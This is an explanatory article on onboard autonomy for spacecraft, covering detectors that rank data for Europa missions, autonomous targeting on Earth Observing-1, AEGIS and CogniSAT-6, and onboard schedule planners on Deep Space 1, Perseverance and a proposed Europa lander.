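Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest*, proposed software that would change these priorities after analyzing the data, for example by moving an image of a plume up and an image spoiled by radiation down. They kept the methods simple because Clipper's RAD750 processor has limited computing power and because scientists are more likely to trust software they understand.

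To find warm spots, the software flags any pixel above 140 kelvin, or about −133°C. In simulated images, it could detect a patch filling only a fifth of a pixel if the patch was at 170 kelvin, similar to the warm fractures on Enceladus. The threshold was high enough to rule out false alarms, but the simulation left out radiation noise.

To detect plumes, the software finds the edge of the moon and searches a ring just outside it for bright patches. Wagstaff and colleagues tested this on 308 spacecraft images of Europa and other bodies. The software scored an image with a plume higher than one without about 77% of the time, while a fixed brightness threshold did so 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Some errors occurred before the plume search began, as when the software mistook a block of bright pixels for the edge of Jupiter's moon Io.

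The surface composition test gave the most worrying result. Clipper's infrared spectrometer produces data files so large that only three to eight can be sent after each flyby. To find the unusual ones, the team tried two programs that rank pixels by how much their spectra stand out. The team mixed laboratory spectra of various minerals into Europa data from the earlier Galileo spacecraft and checked how soon each program picked out the altered pixel. When pixels were chosen at random, the altered pixel had an average rank of 317.

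Both programs picked out sulfur almost immediately. But they gave ulexite, a mineral that contains water, average ranks of 283 and 391, the second of which is worse than chance. Ulexite's spectrum resembles that of Europa's surface, and adding a little of it could make a pixel look more ordinary. A filter given ulexite's spectrum to search for ranked it 34th on average. Novelty detection therefore isn't a reliable backup for finding unfamiliar life, which might produce unremarkable data.

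This software seems to have remained a research project. Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues continued it in 2020 with internal JPL funding (*Responsive Onboard Science for the Europa Clipper Mission*), and Space.com's *An Algorithm May Be the 1st Thing to See Europa Clipper's Coolest Discoveries from Jupiter Moon* called it a potential system. Neither source shows that NASA has adopted it for flight. Wagstaff and colleagues describe a flight computer on which engineers can update software modules separately, so the mission could perhaps still add something like it. They wanted to leave the software off for at least the first flyby and test it on Earth with the real data before turning it on.

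### What a detector gains

An invented example shows how much a detector can help. Suppose a probe has made 10,000 observations, 10 of which contain cells, and it can send only 100 to Earth. If it picks at random, it has about a 90% chance of sending none that contain cells.

Now suppose the probe has a detector that flags 90% of the observations that contain cells (its recall) and 1% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). It flags 9 observations with cells and about 100 without. If the probe sends a random 100 of these 109, about 8 contain cells, roughly 80 times as many as if it chose at random from all its observations.

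The detector may do much worse with an unfamiliar form of life. In the table, the false-positive rate stays at 1% and only the recall changes.

| Method | Observations flagged | Observations with cells among the 100 sent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 0.1 |
| Detector, 90% recall | 109 | 8.3 |
| Detector, 10% recall | 101 | 1.0 |
| Detector, 1% recall | 100 | 0.1 |
| Detector, zero recall | 100 | 0 |

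A detector that misses nine cells out of ten still does ten times better than chance. It breaks even at 1% recall, which is the same as its false-positive rate, and this is not a coincidence. The detector beats random choice if cells are more common among the flagged observations than among all 10,000. For a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f, that means:

10r / (10r + 9,990f) > 10 / 10,000

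This simplifies to r > f. The detector does worse than chance only if it is more likely to flag an empty observation than one with cells, as can happen with ulexite.

False positives matter a great deal when cells are this rare. Clough and colleagues trained a model that is right 87.3% of the time. If a model with that accuracy did equally well on observations with and without cells, it would flag nearly 1,280 of the 10,000 observations, and a random 100 of those flagged would include an average of only 0.7 with cells. Sending the highest-scoring observations first should do better, but we can't calculate how much better from accuracy alone.

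Given these numbers, it would be hard to justify sending data at random just because the detector is imperfect. The stronger objection is that the ground team may not be able to tell which row of the table applies.

### Silent loss and negative results

The ground team can see when a spacecraft sends a corrupted image, but it cannot tell from clean data whether the spacecraft left out something important. For example, if the spacecraft sends 100 clean videos of drifting dust, the team cannot tell from them that ten unsent videos contained cells.

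Deleting an observation loses it silently, whereas one placed low in the queue can still be sent later. This difference is important on a long mission, because the team can return to old data when it has a new idea. It may matter very little for a battery-powered lander, because any data still waiting when the power runs out is also lost.

The choice of data also affects what scientists can conclude from it. In the example with 90% recall, about 8% of the observations sent contain cells, but only 0.1% of all observations do. A scientist who treated the observations sent as a fair sample would think cells were about 80 times more common than they are. The team can correct for this if it knows how the software chose the observations and how often the software is wrong.

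A result with no cells is much harder to interpret. Suppose none of the 100 observations sent contains a cell. If the detector has 90% recall, this is strong evidence that the 10,000 don't include 10 with cells, because the chance of missing all 10 would be less than one in a million. With 10% recall, the probe would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. With zero recall, it would always miss them, so the result would be no evidence of whether they exist.

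Engineers can measure recall for *Bacillus subtilis*, one of the species in HELM's tests, but not for organisms that nobody has seen. If the probe finds no life, scientists could conclude at most that it found none of the kinds its detector can recognize, though headlines would probably omit that qualification.

Random choice avoids this particular problem but gives only weak evidence that cells are absent. If 100 randomly chosen observations contain no cells, scientists can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all observations contain any. In a set of 10,000, almost 300 could still contain cells.

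### Ways to catch the software's mistakes

The simplest remedy is a random reserve, a share of the downlink filled without using the detector. In the example, giving 10 of the 100 places to randomly chosen observations reduces the average number that contain cells from 8.3 to 7.4. If the detector has zero recall, the reserve gives the probe only about a 1% chance of sending an observation that contains a cell, so it is a poor way to find rare life.

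The reserve is better at revealing common things that the detector ignores. If a third of the observations contained cells that don't swim, ten random observations would include at least one with such cells about 98% of the time. If scientists found nothing in 300 random observations accumulated over successive downlinks, they could say with the same 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all observations contain something they would recognize.

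A list of every observation on board would use even less data. HELM's utility, novelty and quality figures take up about 0.2 kilobytes per video, so a list covering 10,000 videos would need 2 megabytes, or about 1% of the lander's minimum data return. The team could then see that a group of odd observations exists and ask for one. Wronkiewicz and colleagues want such requests to go ahead of anything the software has chosen. However, the list would not reflect anything the software missed, such as a cell that HELM never detected as a particle.

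Thumbnails and context frames, which show a whole scene at low resolution or with little processing, are a more independent check. People at Mono Lake could find swimmers in the motion history images even though the tracking had gone wrong. These images average 355 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would total more than 3.5 gigabytes, far too much for the lander to send. Versions a hundredth of the size would total about 36 megabytes but might be too coarse to show a single cell. A mission could send thumbnails for a random selection of observations and larger images only for those that the software or the team had picked out.

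Wronkiewicz and colleagues recommend keeping raw observations on board so that scientists can still request them and the software can process them again with new settings. Storage limits how long the observations can be kept. Clipper's 550 gigabits of storage would hold only about 55 of the OWLS microscope's videos, and the team at Mono Lake recorded hundreds of gigabytes a day. A lander with a handful of samples might be able to keep all its data until scientists on Earth reply, but one with a continuously running instrument would soon have to delete some.

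The lowest-ranked data are the most likely to show that the ranking is wrong, so deleting them first can destroy that evidence. If a mission has to delete raw data before the team has replied, it should protect a random selection in storage as well as in the downlink.

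## Choosing what to observe next

Ranking software works on data a spacecraft has already collected. If a camera records a plume rising from Europa, the software can move that image up the queue, but scientists would also want a closer picture and a spectrum of the gas. To get those while the plume was still in view, the spacecraft would have to point its instruments somewhere the ground team hadn't planned.

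Software aboard an Earth satellite, Mars rovers and, in 2025, a briefcase-sized satellite has chosen what to observe next. The loop is much the same each time, starting with a search of a first image for candidates, such as hot pixels or rocks. The software scores these against criteria that scientists have set. It then checks that the spacecraft has the power, storage and time for another measurement and can make it safely, for example without exposing an instrument to the Sun. Finally, it points the instrument and measures, and the result may start the loop again.

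Scientists decide in advance what counts as interesting, and the software looks for places that match.

### Eruptions and floods from orbit

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite launched in November 2000 to test new cameras for studying land. It later ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, JPL software that searched its images for eruptions, floods, melting ice and changes in cloud cover. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) describe how the software worked in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*.

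The software ran on about 4 million instructions per second, less than a sixtieth of what Perseverance's processor can manage. The satellite's spectrometer recorded 220 wavelength bands, but the software could use only 12 of them, and only with partial calibration. The tests therefore had to be simple. To find lava, the software looked for peaks in the infrared. To follow a lake as it thawed, it sorted pixels into ice and water and calculated:

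ice / (ice + water)

A lake with 900 ice pixels and 100 water pixels (invented numbers) scores 0.9, and a drop to 0.4 on a later pass would show that the ice was melting. For floods, the software compared land and water counts with those from an earlier image of the same place. Scientists wrote the first of these tests by studying images by hand. The team later trained models that did as well or better.

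When a test found something, the software sent the onboard planner a request for another observation. After an eruption, it requested another image of the volcano. After a flood, it could request images of neighbouring areas on later orbits, to see how far the water had spread. If a volcano was quiet, the satellite didn't send the image to Earth.

The software first succeeded with a volcano on 7 May 2004. According to NASA, it detected heat from Mount Erebus in Antarctica and ordered new observations, which the satellite made several hours later. Scientists then checked the data and confirmed the heat was real. Erebus was an easy test because it has a well-known lava lake. The software could be more useful at unmonitored volcanoes. JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* notes that it could typically take months to learn that a remote volcano was active.

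The software operated the satellite until 2017. By then it had acquired more than 67,000 images and issued about 3 million commands, according to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. Many of its volcano observations began with alerts from other satellites and from instruments on the ground. More than 35% of the scenes that these alerts triggered showed active heat, over 100 times the rate for a satellite sensor that monitors continuously. That is a good result for the whole network, but it doesn't measure how often the onboard detection alone was right.

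### Rocks on Mars

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is JPL software that chooses targets for a rover's instruments. Opportunity received it in 2010, Curiosity began using it routinely in May 2016, and Perseverance uses it too. The clearest published results come from Curiosity's ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and analyses the resulting vapour to determine the rock's composition. ChemCam measures only a very small area at a time, so it needs precise aiming.

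After a drive, Curiosity normally sends pictures of its new surroundings to Earth and waits for scientists to choose a rock to study. The AEGIS software lets the rover choose without waiting. It finds rocks in the navigation camera's images, rejects unsuitable ones and ranks the rest by how well they match the scientists' criteria. The ChemCam instrument then measures the best match immediately. AEGIS takes tens to hundreds of seconds to analyse a scene.

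The Mars rover used its AEGIS software 54 times in its first 11 months, according to *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017). Over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, it chose the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. In 54 attempts, those rates would give about 50 successful choices instead of 13.

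The 24% is an estimate, not the result of a parallel trial, but the gap is so wide that the exact baseline hardly matters. Even if pointing without AEGIS had hit the right material half the time, AEGIS would have nearly doubled the rate. The desired material was outcrop, or exposed bedrock, so the 93% shows that AEGIS could find outcrop, but not that a geologist would have chosen the same piece of it.

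*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), the paper behind these results, also describes a second mode in which scientists choose the target and the software corrects the aim by a few milliradians. At 3 metres, an error of 3 milliradians moves the laser by 9 millimetres, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein. The software makes almost no scientific decisions in this mode, but it can save the team from repeating an observation.

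Scientists on Earth still selected most of ChemCam's targets after AEGIS was installed, as Space.com's *Mars Rover Curiosity Can Now Fire Laser On Its Own* reported. AEGIS was most useful when the team was hard to reach, such as during a long drive, so it seldom had to choose a target when a scientist had already picked one.

### Looking ahead in 90 seconds

Earth Observing-1 could take hours to make its second observation. Dynamic Targeting, another JPL project, makes it during the same pass.

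JPL first tested the idea in flight in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite 500 kilometres above Earth. The satellite tilts forward, photographs the ground ahead, looks for clouds and tilts back to photograph a clear area as it passes overhead. It has 60 seconds to do this if it looks 40 degrees ahead, 74 seconds at 45 degrees and 90 seconds at 50. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, give the method in four steps:

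1. A neural network, a type of learned model, marks the clouds in the first image.
2. The software calculates how cloudy each strip of the image is, from one side of the satellite's track to the other.
3. It adds up the cloud within a window as wide as the area the camera will photograph, for each possible position of the window.
4. It picks the clearest window and looks up how far the satellite should roll to see it.

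The roll angles come from a table that people calculate on the ground before the pass. If the neural network misjudges a cloud, the worst it can do is choose a poor entry from that table.

Two problems came up in flight. The camera records its wavelength bands one after another, and at 50 degrees they didn't line up. The early cloud detector compared several bands, so the team switched to one that needs only a single band. The Earth also rotates between the two pictures. At the equator the ground moves at about 465 metres per second, or almost 42 kilometres in 90 seconds, so the team corrected the roll angles for this motion.

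JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) calls this test the first time a satellite has looked ahead, analysed the images with onboard AI and decided where to point. The underlying idea was already in use. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), written before the test, notes that Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite routinely uses a camera to steer its main instrument away from clouds.

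Clouds block the view of optical instruments as much as two-thirds of the time, so avoiding them perfectly could at most triple the share of usable images. JPL's account of the test gives no figure for the actual gain. The flights showed that a small satellite can complete the whole loop in time to avoid clouds, which are common. JPL left the search for storms, fires and eruptions to later tests.

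### Why mistakes were cheap

These projects had several advantages that a spacecraft looking for plumes at Europa would partly or wholly lack.

| | Earth Observing-1 | AEGIS on Curiosity | CogniSAT-6 | Plume during a Europa flyby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software looks for | Heat, water and ice, which scientists had studied in many images | Rock types that scientists specify | Clouds | Something nobody has photographed clearly at Europa |
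| Next opportunity | At least ten passes every 16 days | More rocks at the next stop | Another cloudy scene within hours | Perhaps never |
| Cost of a mistake | One of about 100 observations a week | A few minutes and some laser shots | One picture | Part of a pass over Europa |
| When people can change the criteria | Between passes | Between drives | Between tests | Between flybys |

The last row is the most encouraging for Europa because scientists could study the software's choices and adjust its thresholds in the weeks between Clipper's flybys.

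It is also easier to learn how good the software is when its mistakes do little harm. If Earth Observing-1 mistakenly took a second picture of a quiet volcano, it wasted only that picture. After a few hundred such cases, a team can estimate the software's false-alarm rate quite well. Clipper's flybys would provide far fewer cases, and perhaps none will include a plume.

### A plume during one flyby

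Suppose a spacecraft approaching Europa photographs the moon's edge, and its software finds a bright patch just above the surface. A message to Earth and a reply would take at least 66 minutes. In that time, a spacecraft passing at an assumed 4.5 kilometres per second would travel almost 18,000 kilometres, more than five times the width of Europa, and its view would have changed completely.

*AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026), a review of autonomous experiments, recommends delegating decisions about opportunities that expire, while keeping ways to consult people or pause. The plume is a very clear example of such an opportunity, so the main doubt is whether the software can recognize it.

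There are no good training images of plumes at Europa, but a detector doesn't necessarily need them. The plume search that Wagstaff and colleagues tested for Clipper uses the moon's outline instead. JPL has also used data from the European Rosetta spacecraft to show that software could detect and image plumes from a comet. That work helped inspire Dynamic Targeting.

Recognizing plumes reliably is harder. The Clipper software's 77% success in ranking images with plumes above those without is useful for ordering a queue, where a mistake may only delay an image, but it is weak grounds for interrupting a flyby. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports a large increase in the value of measurements of volcanic plumes on Earth, but with high-quality detectors. The team still hoped to build a large set of plume images to test such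 detectors properly, and a Europa mission will have far fewer images to work with.

The camera also has to point accurately at the target once the software has found it. In January 2026, researchers trained a model on board a spacecraft to recognize the Moon and used the model to turn the spacecraft towards it. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports five runs, and the measured pointing accuracy varied by more than a factor of ten between them. The researchers changed the software along the way, including adding a filter to smooth the commands. As with CogniSAT-6's misaligned bands, they could see what went wrong and try again, but trying again would not help if a plume had stopped by the next flyby.

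CogniSAT-6 also has to turn its whole body between its two pictures, which takes up most of the time available. If a spacecraft at Europa did the same, every instrument fixed to its body would turn away from its planned target. An instrument that can swivel separately avoids this, but *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception* reports that highly agile sensors are rare.

None of this rules out retargeting, because a rare event can justify a lot of false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plume is visible on one flyby in 50. The detector catches it 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other flybys. Over 50 flybys, it would flag an average of 0.8 real plumes and 2.45 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. Acting on an alarm is still worthwhile if:

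p × V > C

Switching to a close look is justified when pV is at least C, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, V is the value of a close look at a real plume, and C is the value of the observation it replaces. If p is a quarter, a close look at a real plume needs to be worth only four times as much as the planned observation. For the first clear view of a plume at Europa, most scientists would probably accept a much lower chance that the alarm is real.

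If the software misses a plume, the mission is no worse off than it would be without the software, because the spacecraft carries on with its planned observations. If the ground team later found the plume in the first image, it could aim at the same spot on the next flyby, which might be enough if the plume was long-lasting or returned regularly. Chien and colleagues suggested in 2005 that a Europa orbiter could monitor the areas under the greatest tidal stress, where Jupiter's gravity flexes the ice most. The ground team could plan such observations itself. Onboard retargeting therefore adds most when a plume is active during one flyby and gone by the next.

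### Following a surprise or finishing the map

Even when an alarm is correct, turning the camera to follow a plume may leave a gap in the map of Europa. Each flyby crosses only part of the moon, so scientists have to build up the map from many passes, and the spacecraft may not cross the same ground again under similar conditions.

The map also matters for understanding the plume. Scientists would want to know whether the plume came from a fracture, and how that fracture differed from quiet ones. If the mission always pointed its instruments at activity, it would collect detailed data on a few places and have little to compare them with.

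On Earth Observing-1, this conflict arose when two observations together needed more power than the satellite had. The planner could resolve it by deleting either one. The satellite would pass over the same place again within days, so a bad choice rarely mattered much. A Europa mission would need firmer rules about what the software may give up.

Scoring alone doesn't supply those rules. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) defines the goal of Dynamic Targeting as measuring as many high-value targets as possible within the satellite's energy limits. Many existing methods are "greedy", meaning they take the best target available at each moment. A greedy program might use all its spare time on a faint smudge early in a flyby and have none left for an obvious plume ten minutes later. Dynamic programming, which compares whole sequences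 of choices, can save time and energy for later targets, but only for those it knows about. A lookahead camera shows little of the path ahead. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) addresses this in simulations by adding data from weather satellites in much higher orbits, but Europa has no such satellites.

A simpler approach is to limit how much planned time the software can redirect. Suppose each flyby includes 60 minutes of mapping and the software may redirect 5% of it, or 3 minutes. If the detector is useless and raises an alarm on every flyby, the mission loses 150 of its 3,000 minutes of mapping over 50 flybys. At the error rates in the earlier example, the detector would raise about three alarms in the whole mission, and the mission would lose about 10 minutes of mapping, or 0.3% of the total.

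The limit should apply to each flyby separately. If the software could draw on all 150 minutes at any time, a faulty detector could use up two and a half flybys before anyone on Earth noticed. The 3 minutes should also include turning. If the probe takes a minute to point at the plume and another to return, only one minute is left to observe it, so a very small allowance may be worthless.

Another weakness of a fixed share is that it treats all minutes alike. Three minutes at closest approach, when the camera can capture the finest detail, may be worth more than ten on the way in. The ground team could protect some observations and let the software replace only the others. It could also set the share at zero for the first flyby and raise it once real images had shown how often the detector was wrong. Wagstaff and colleagues wanted to leave their software off for the first flyby, which has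 the same effect as a share of zero.

Alternatively, the team could leave the 3 minutes out of the mapping plan from the start and give them a default target, such as another look at the edge of the moon. If the software found a plume, the spacecraft would observe that instead. The map would be slightly smaller, but the team would know before the flyby exactly which parts would be missing, and a false alarm could lose them only the default observation.

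## Rearranging the schedule on board

A spacecraft that turns to photograph a plume, or spends an extra hour digging, has less time and energy for its other planned activities. If the ground team hasn't left enough slack to absorb the change, software on board has to rearrange the rest of the schedule. NASA first tried such software in deep space in 1999.

### Remote Agent

Remote Agent was an experiment on Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft built to test new technology. Its planner turned goals into a schedule, and its executive carried out the schedule by breaking each activity into commands. Its diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of how the spacecraft should behave, worked out what had failed and suggested a repair.

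*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes two runs totalling about 48 hours. The software planned engineering work such as optical navigation, in which a spacecraft finds its position from pictures. It also worked around simulated failures, including a thruster that wouldn't fire.

Partway through the first run, Remote Agent froze and left the ion engine on past its scheduled shutdown. Two parts of the executive ran side by side and exchanged messages. One checked for a message, found nothing and prepared to wait. The other sent its message between the check and the wait, so the first part missed it. This left them in a deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for the other. Engineers on Earth stopped the experiment, traced the cause and ran a shorter version a few days later that met the remaining goals.

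Ground tests had missed the fault because it depended on timing. The gap was very short, and in the tests the message had always arrived before or after it. Testing more schedules wouldn't necessarily have exposed the fault, since the same schedule could run perfectly many times and then freeze. The planner's schedule was fine, but the program that was supposed to carry it out had stopped.

Few planners have flown since. Gaines and colleagues name the one on Earth Observing-1 and another on IPEX, a small satellite that flew for about 14 months.

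### Why Perseverance needed a planner

The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner since 5 October 2023, after about two years of testing. Before that, it ran fixed command sequences, which also set when it woke and slept.

Teams that work this way leave a lot of slack. Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*, cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities under-ran their predictions by 28% on average. At that rate, an activity with a 100-minute slot would finish in 72 minutes. The rover would then sit awake, using energy, until the next start time. (Gaines and colleagues cite the same study for a slightly different figure, saying that command sequences finished more than 20% early.)

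Planners on Earth deliberately left slack in the schedule because an activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. The team would then have to work out where the plan had failed. The planners set durations long enough that such failures occurred in fewer than one plan in 100.

If the rover could fill all the spare time, it would fit in up to 39% more activity (100 divided by 72). This is a rough upper limit that no planner could reach in practice, because some activities have to happen at particular times and the rover often runs short of energy before it runs short of time.

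### How the planner builds a schedule

The ground team now sends a list of activities instead of a timetable. Each activity has a priority, an expected duration and a window in which it may start. The team can also specify how activities depend on each other. For example, it might let the rover use its arm only if a drive has succeeded, but let it take a picture once the drive has ended, even if the drive failed.

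The planner, which JPL calls On Board Planner, then builds a schedule like this:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it hasn't yet considered.
2. It finds the times when the activity could run, given its window, the activities it depends on and the equipment already in use.
3. It checks whether the rover could be awake then, have the necessary parts warm and keep enough charge in its battery.
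4. If it finds a time that passes every check, it puts the activity there. Otherwise it leaves the activity out. Either way, it moves on to the next one.

For the energy check, the planner keeps a forecast of the battery's charge through the day. The charge falls while the rover is awake and recovers while it sleeps, because the computer and other equipment use more power when awake than the plutonium generator supplies. Each activity the planner adds lowers the forecast from the time the activity starts, so an activity can fail the check even if nothing else is happening at the time.

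Once the planner has placed an activity, it doesn't move or remove that activity to make room for another. Going back to try other arrangements, called backtracking, would often produce a better schedule, but it would take more computing time on the RAD750 processor, which also has to run the rest of the rover's software. JPL estimates that leaving out backtracking keeps each run under 30 seconds.

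Long lists slow the planner even without backtracking. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives a formula for the planner's running time that includes a term proportional to the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities would make that term eight times as large. The team can send up to 100 activities, but the planner considers only some of them at a time and adds more as the rover finishes earlier ones.

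### Adjusting the schedule during the day

A second program, the plan controller, checks the schedule once a second and can change start times without running the planner again. If an activity finishes early and the next one is ready, the controller can start it sooner. If a motor is still too cold, the controller can delay the activity and keep heating the motor. If the delay grows too long, the controller removes the activity from the schedule and returns it to the planner, which looks for another time.

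The planner also runs again on a timer about once an hour, and whenever the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. Since each run takes time, the planner can't schedule anything new to start in the next short interval, which JPL calls the commit window. Otherwise, the first activity in a new schedule might be due to start before the planner had finished. The controller handles activities already due in the commit window.

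In this simplified example with invented figures, a rover has three activities to fit in and can use 1,000 watt-hours before its battery reaches the minimum the team has set.

| Activity, in priority order | Predicted energy | First schedule | New schedule after a short drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 600 Wh | Included, leaving 400 Wh | Finished, having used only 450 Wh |
| Rock measurement | 500 Wh | Left out | Included, leaving 50 Wh |
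| Panorama | 450 Wh | Left out | Left out |

At first, the planner has room only for the drive. The drive then goes better than expected and leaves 550 watt-hours, so the planner runs again and adds the rock measurement. With a fixed sequence, the rover would have saved the energy for another day, and the team would have had to plan the measurement again.

The example also shows a drawback of not backtracking. The rock measurement and the panorama together need 950 watt-hours, so the rover could have done both if it had skipped the drive, but the planner never evaluates that option. This is the right result if the drive matters more than the other two activities combined, but not if the team ranked it first only because it matters more than either one alone.

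In practice, the energy an activity needs depends on when it runs and what else is scheduled. Two activities that use the same motors can share one warm-up, and an activity early in the morning needs more heating than the same one at noon.

Choosing the priorities is therefore an important part of the ground team's job. It is difficult because the planner may apply the same order to many different situations in one day. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype tool that helps the team set priorities by simulating many possible versions of the day. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), the scheduler on Earth uses the same core algorithm as the one on the rover, so the team can predict what the rover may do with a plan and later reconstruct what it did.

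### Results on Mars

JPL introduced the planner in two stages. The first mostly kept activities in their original order but let the rover finish them sooner and go back to sleep, which saved energy for later days. *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes a second version that can also reorder activities within the team's limits, extend a drive and add optional activities. This lets the rover use saved energy on the same day.

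*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had operated the rover for over 700 Martian days, carrying out more than 12,000 activities and driving it over 20 kilometres. The planner revised the schedule about 16 times a day, but this figure seems to include every run, even routine ones after waking up or when the hourly timer goes off. Many of these runs may have changed very little.

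The software has been reliable enough that, in two years, the team never had to go back to fixed sequences because of a fault. It chose to go back to them in November 2023, for a little over three weeks around solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. The rover may have had too little to do then to make a planner worth using. Still, the planner's record over those two years doesn't include the kind of long communication gap that makes onboard planning attractive at Europa.

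Ordinary plans are a closer match. Chien counts 384 plans covering 656 Martian days up to late September 2025, or about 42 hours per plan, which is almost exactly the length of a blackout on Europa. But Perseverance can usually send data home during those 42 hours, so the ground team has a chance to notice a problem.

One benefit came in the first few months, when a drive went 70 metres farther than predicted and freed a whole day for other work. The planner also improved some measurements. The SHERLOC instrument works best within a certain temperature range, but fixed sequences often overheated it because the team had allowed for a colder day. The planner can start heating later or start the measurement sooner.

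The rover's overall gain in science is harder to estimate. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that the rover had completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the total. These figures leave out a gain he considers more valuable. If the rover ends a day with more charge, the team can skip some recharging days and finish long projects sooner.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper for an increase in science productivity of more than 10%. That is consistent with Chien's 7.7% plus a further gain from the skipped recharging days. But rover productivity has no standard unit. A comparison with the rover's earlier years would also reflect changes in terrain and in the team's experience, and a comparison with a simulated fixed sequence would depend on how cautious the simulated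 team was. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, say more cautiously that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly.

Either way, the gain is well short of 39%, partly because Perseverance can't always store the energy it saves. In the first months, about 20% of the savings went to waste because the battery had reached its charging limit.

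A Europa lander wouldn't have this problem. Its battery would only run down, so energy saved in the first week would still be there in the third, apart from small losses. This suggests rescheduling would be worth more on Europa than on Mars. But a lander couldn't recover from using too much energy, as a rover can by sleeping. Perseverance's team had also run the rover with fixed sequences for more than two years before handing over to the planner, so they had good estimates of how long activities take, whereas a lander would begin with guesses about how hard the ice is.

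### Planning by value for a Europa lander

JPL's planning software for the lander concept, MEXEC (Multi-mission EXECutive), gives each task a utility, a number for how valuable its result is to the mission. It then searches for the combination of tasks with the highest total utility instead of following a strict priority order. In the rover example, if the drive had a utility of 10 and the other two activities had 6 each, this kind of planner could drop the drive and do the other two, for a total of 12 instead of 10.

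Considering every possible order of every small task would make the search very slow, so Russino and colleagues arrange the tasks in a hierarchy. One large task, such as returning the results from a sample, breaks down into digging, collecting, transferring, analysing and sending. The lander can dig at three sites, with three targets at each, and send either raw or compressed data, which makes 18 versions of the task. If it has already dug at a site, it can skip the digging.

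The lander gets credit for a task only when it has completed every step. If it collected and analysed an excellent sample but ran out of power before sending the results, it would score nothing for that sample. Most of the credit comes from sending data. Raw data earn more credit than compressed data but require more energy. The credit for sampling varies from site to site, and the software can change it as results come in.

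Treating all the steps as one block keeps the lander from collecting samples that it won't have the energy to report on. Russino and colleagues point out that this could be the wrong choice if digging and sampling took little energy and communication took a lot. The lander might then do better to analyse several samples and send data only from the best. The team accepts this bias because they expect digging and sampling to use most of the energy.

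TRACE, another JPL prototype for the lander, follows a flow chart in which engineers lay out the activities and the responses to failures. It is closer to an elaborate conditional sequence than to a planner, and it has the strengths and weaknesses of a conditional sequence.

To find out how much onboard planning helps, Russino and colleagues compared four ways of running the mission:

- a fixed plan with no way to recover from failures
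- a fixed plan in which the lander waits for Earth after a failure, much as Mars rovers have done
- a flexible plan in which the lander can shift start times but can't make a new schedule
- a flexible plan in which the lander can also make a new schedule and look for a better one

In simulations, shifting start times and making new schedules each raised utility significantly. Combining the two also gave more consistent results than fixed plans. Given the simulations' assumptions, the ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of the differences between them.

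The field trial on the Matanuska Glacier showed that the planning software could work with a real arm and real cameras. It couldn't show which of the four methods would return the most science in 30 days, because that would require many complete missions with each method.

Even a perfect simulation would measure success by utility values that the engineers chose. A planner that scores 20% higher is more useful to scientists only if those values reflect what the scientists want.

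### When the points are wrong

Imagine that a lander has found a possible biosignature and has 90 units of energy left. It can do three things:

- analyse a new sample and send compressed results, for 30 units of energy and 10 points
- analyse a new sample and send raw data, for 40 units and 14 points
- run a blank, meaning a test with no sample in the instrument, for 20 units

A blank shows whether the signal could have come from contamination inside the lander. The engineers were thinking about samples when they wrote the utility function, so they gave blanks no points.

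The planner therefore chooses three new samples with compressed results, for 30 points. At this stage, most scientists would probably rather run a blank, take a second sample from the same spot with raw data, and take a third to see whether the result repeats. That plan also uses 90 units but scores only 24 points. The planner's calculations are correct, and a faster computer or a better search would give the same answer.

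Suppose the engineers notice this before launch and give each blank 8 points.

| Plan, each using 90 units of energy | Points if blanks earn nothing | Points if each blank earns 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three samples with compressed results | 30 | 30 |
| One sample with raw data, one with compressed results, one blank | 24 | 32 |
| One sample with compressed results, three blanks | 10 | 34 |

The scientists' plan now beats the original, but the planner finds a third plan that scores even higher. That plan runs three blanks, although the second and third add very little. The engineers could fix this by giving points only for the first blank, and only after a positive result. The scientists' plan then scores highest, at least until another situation nobody considered comes up.

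Scientists don't need to agree on exactly how many points a blank is worth. If only the first blank counts, the scientists' plan scores 24 plus the value of the blank, so it wins whenever a blank is worth more than 6 points. Values of 8 and 15 would therefore produce the same plan. A team could look for such thresholds before launch by varying each number and seeing when the plan changes. It would then know which numbers were worth arguing about. This method can't reveal something that the function leaves out, as it did the blanks at first. To find such omissions, scientists would have to look at the plans and say which ones they would be unhappy with.

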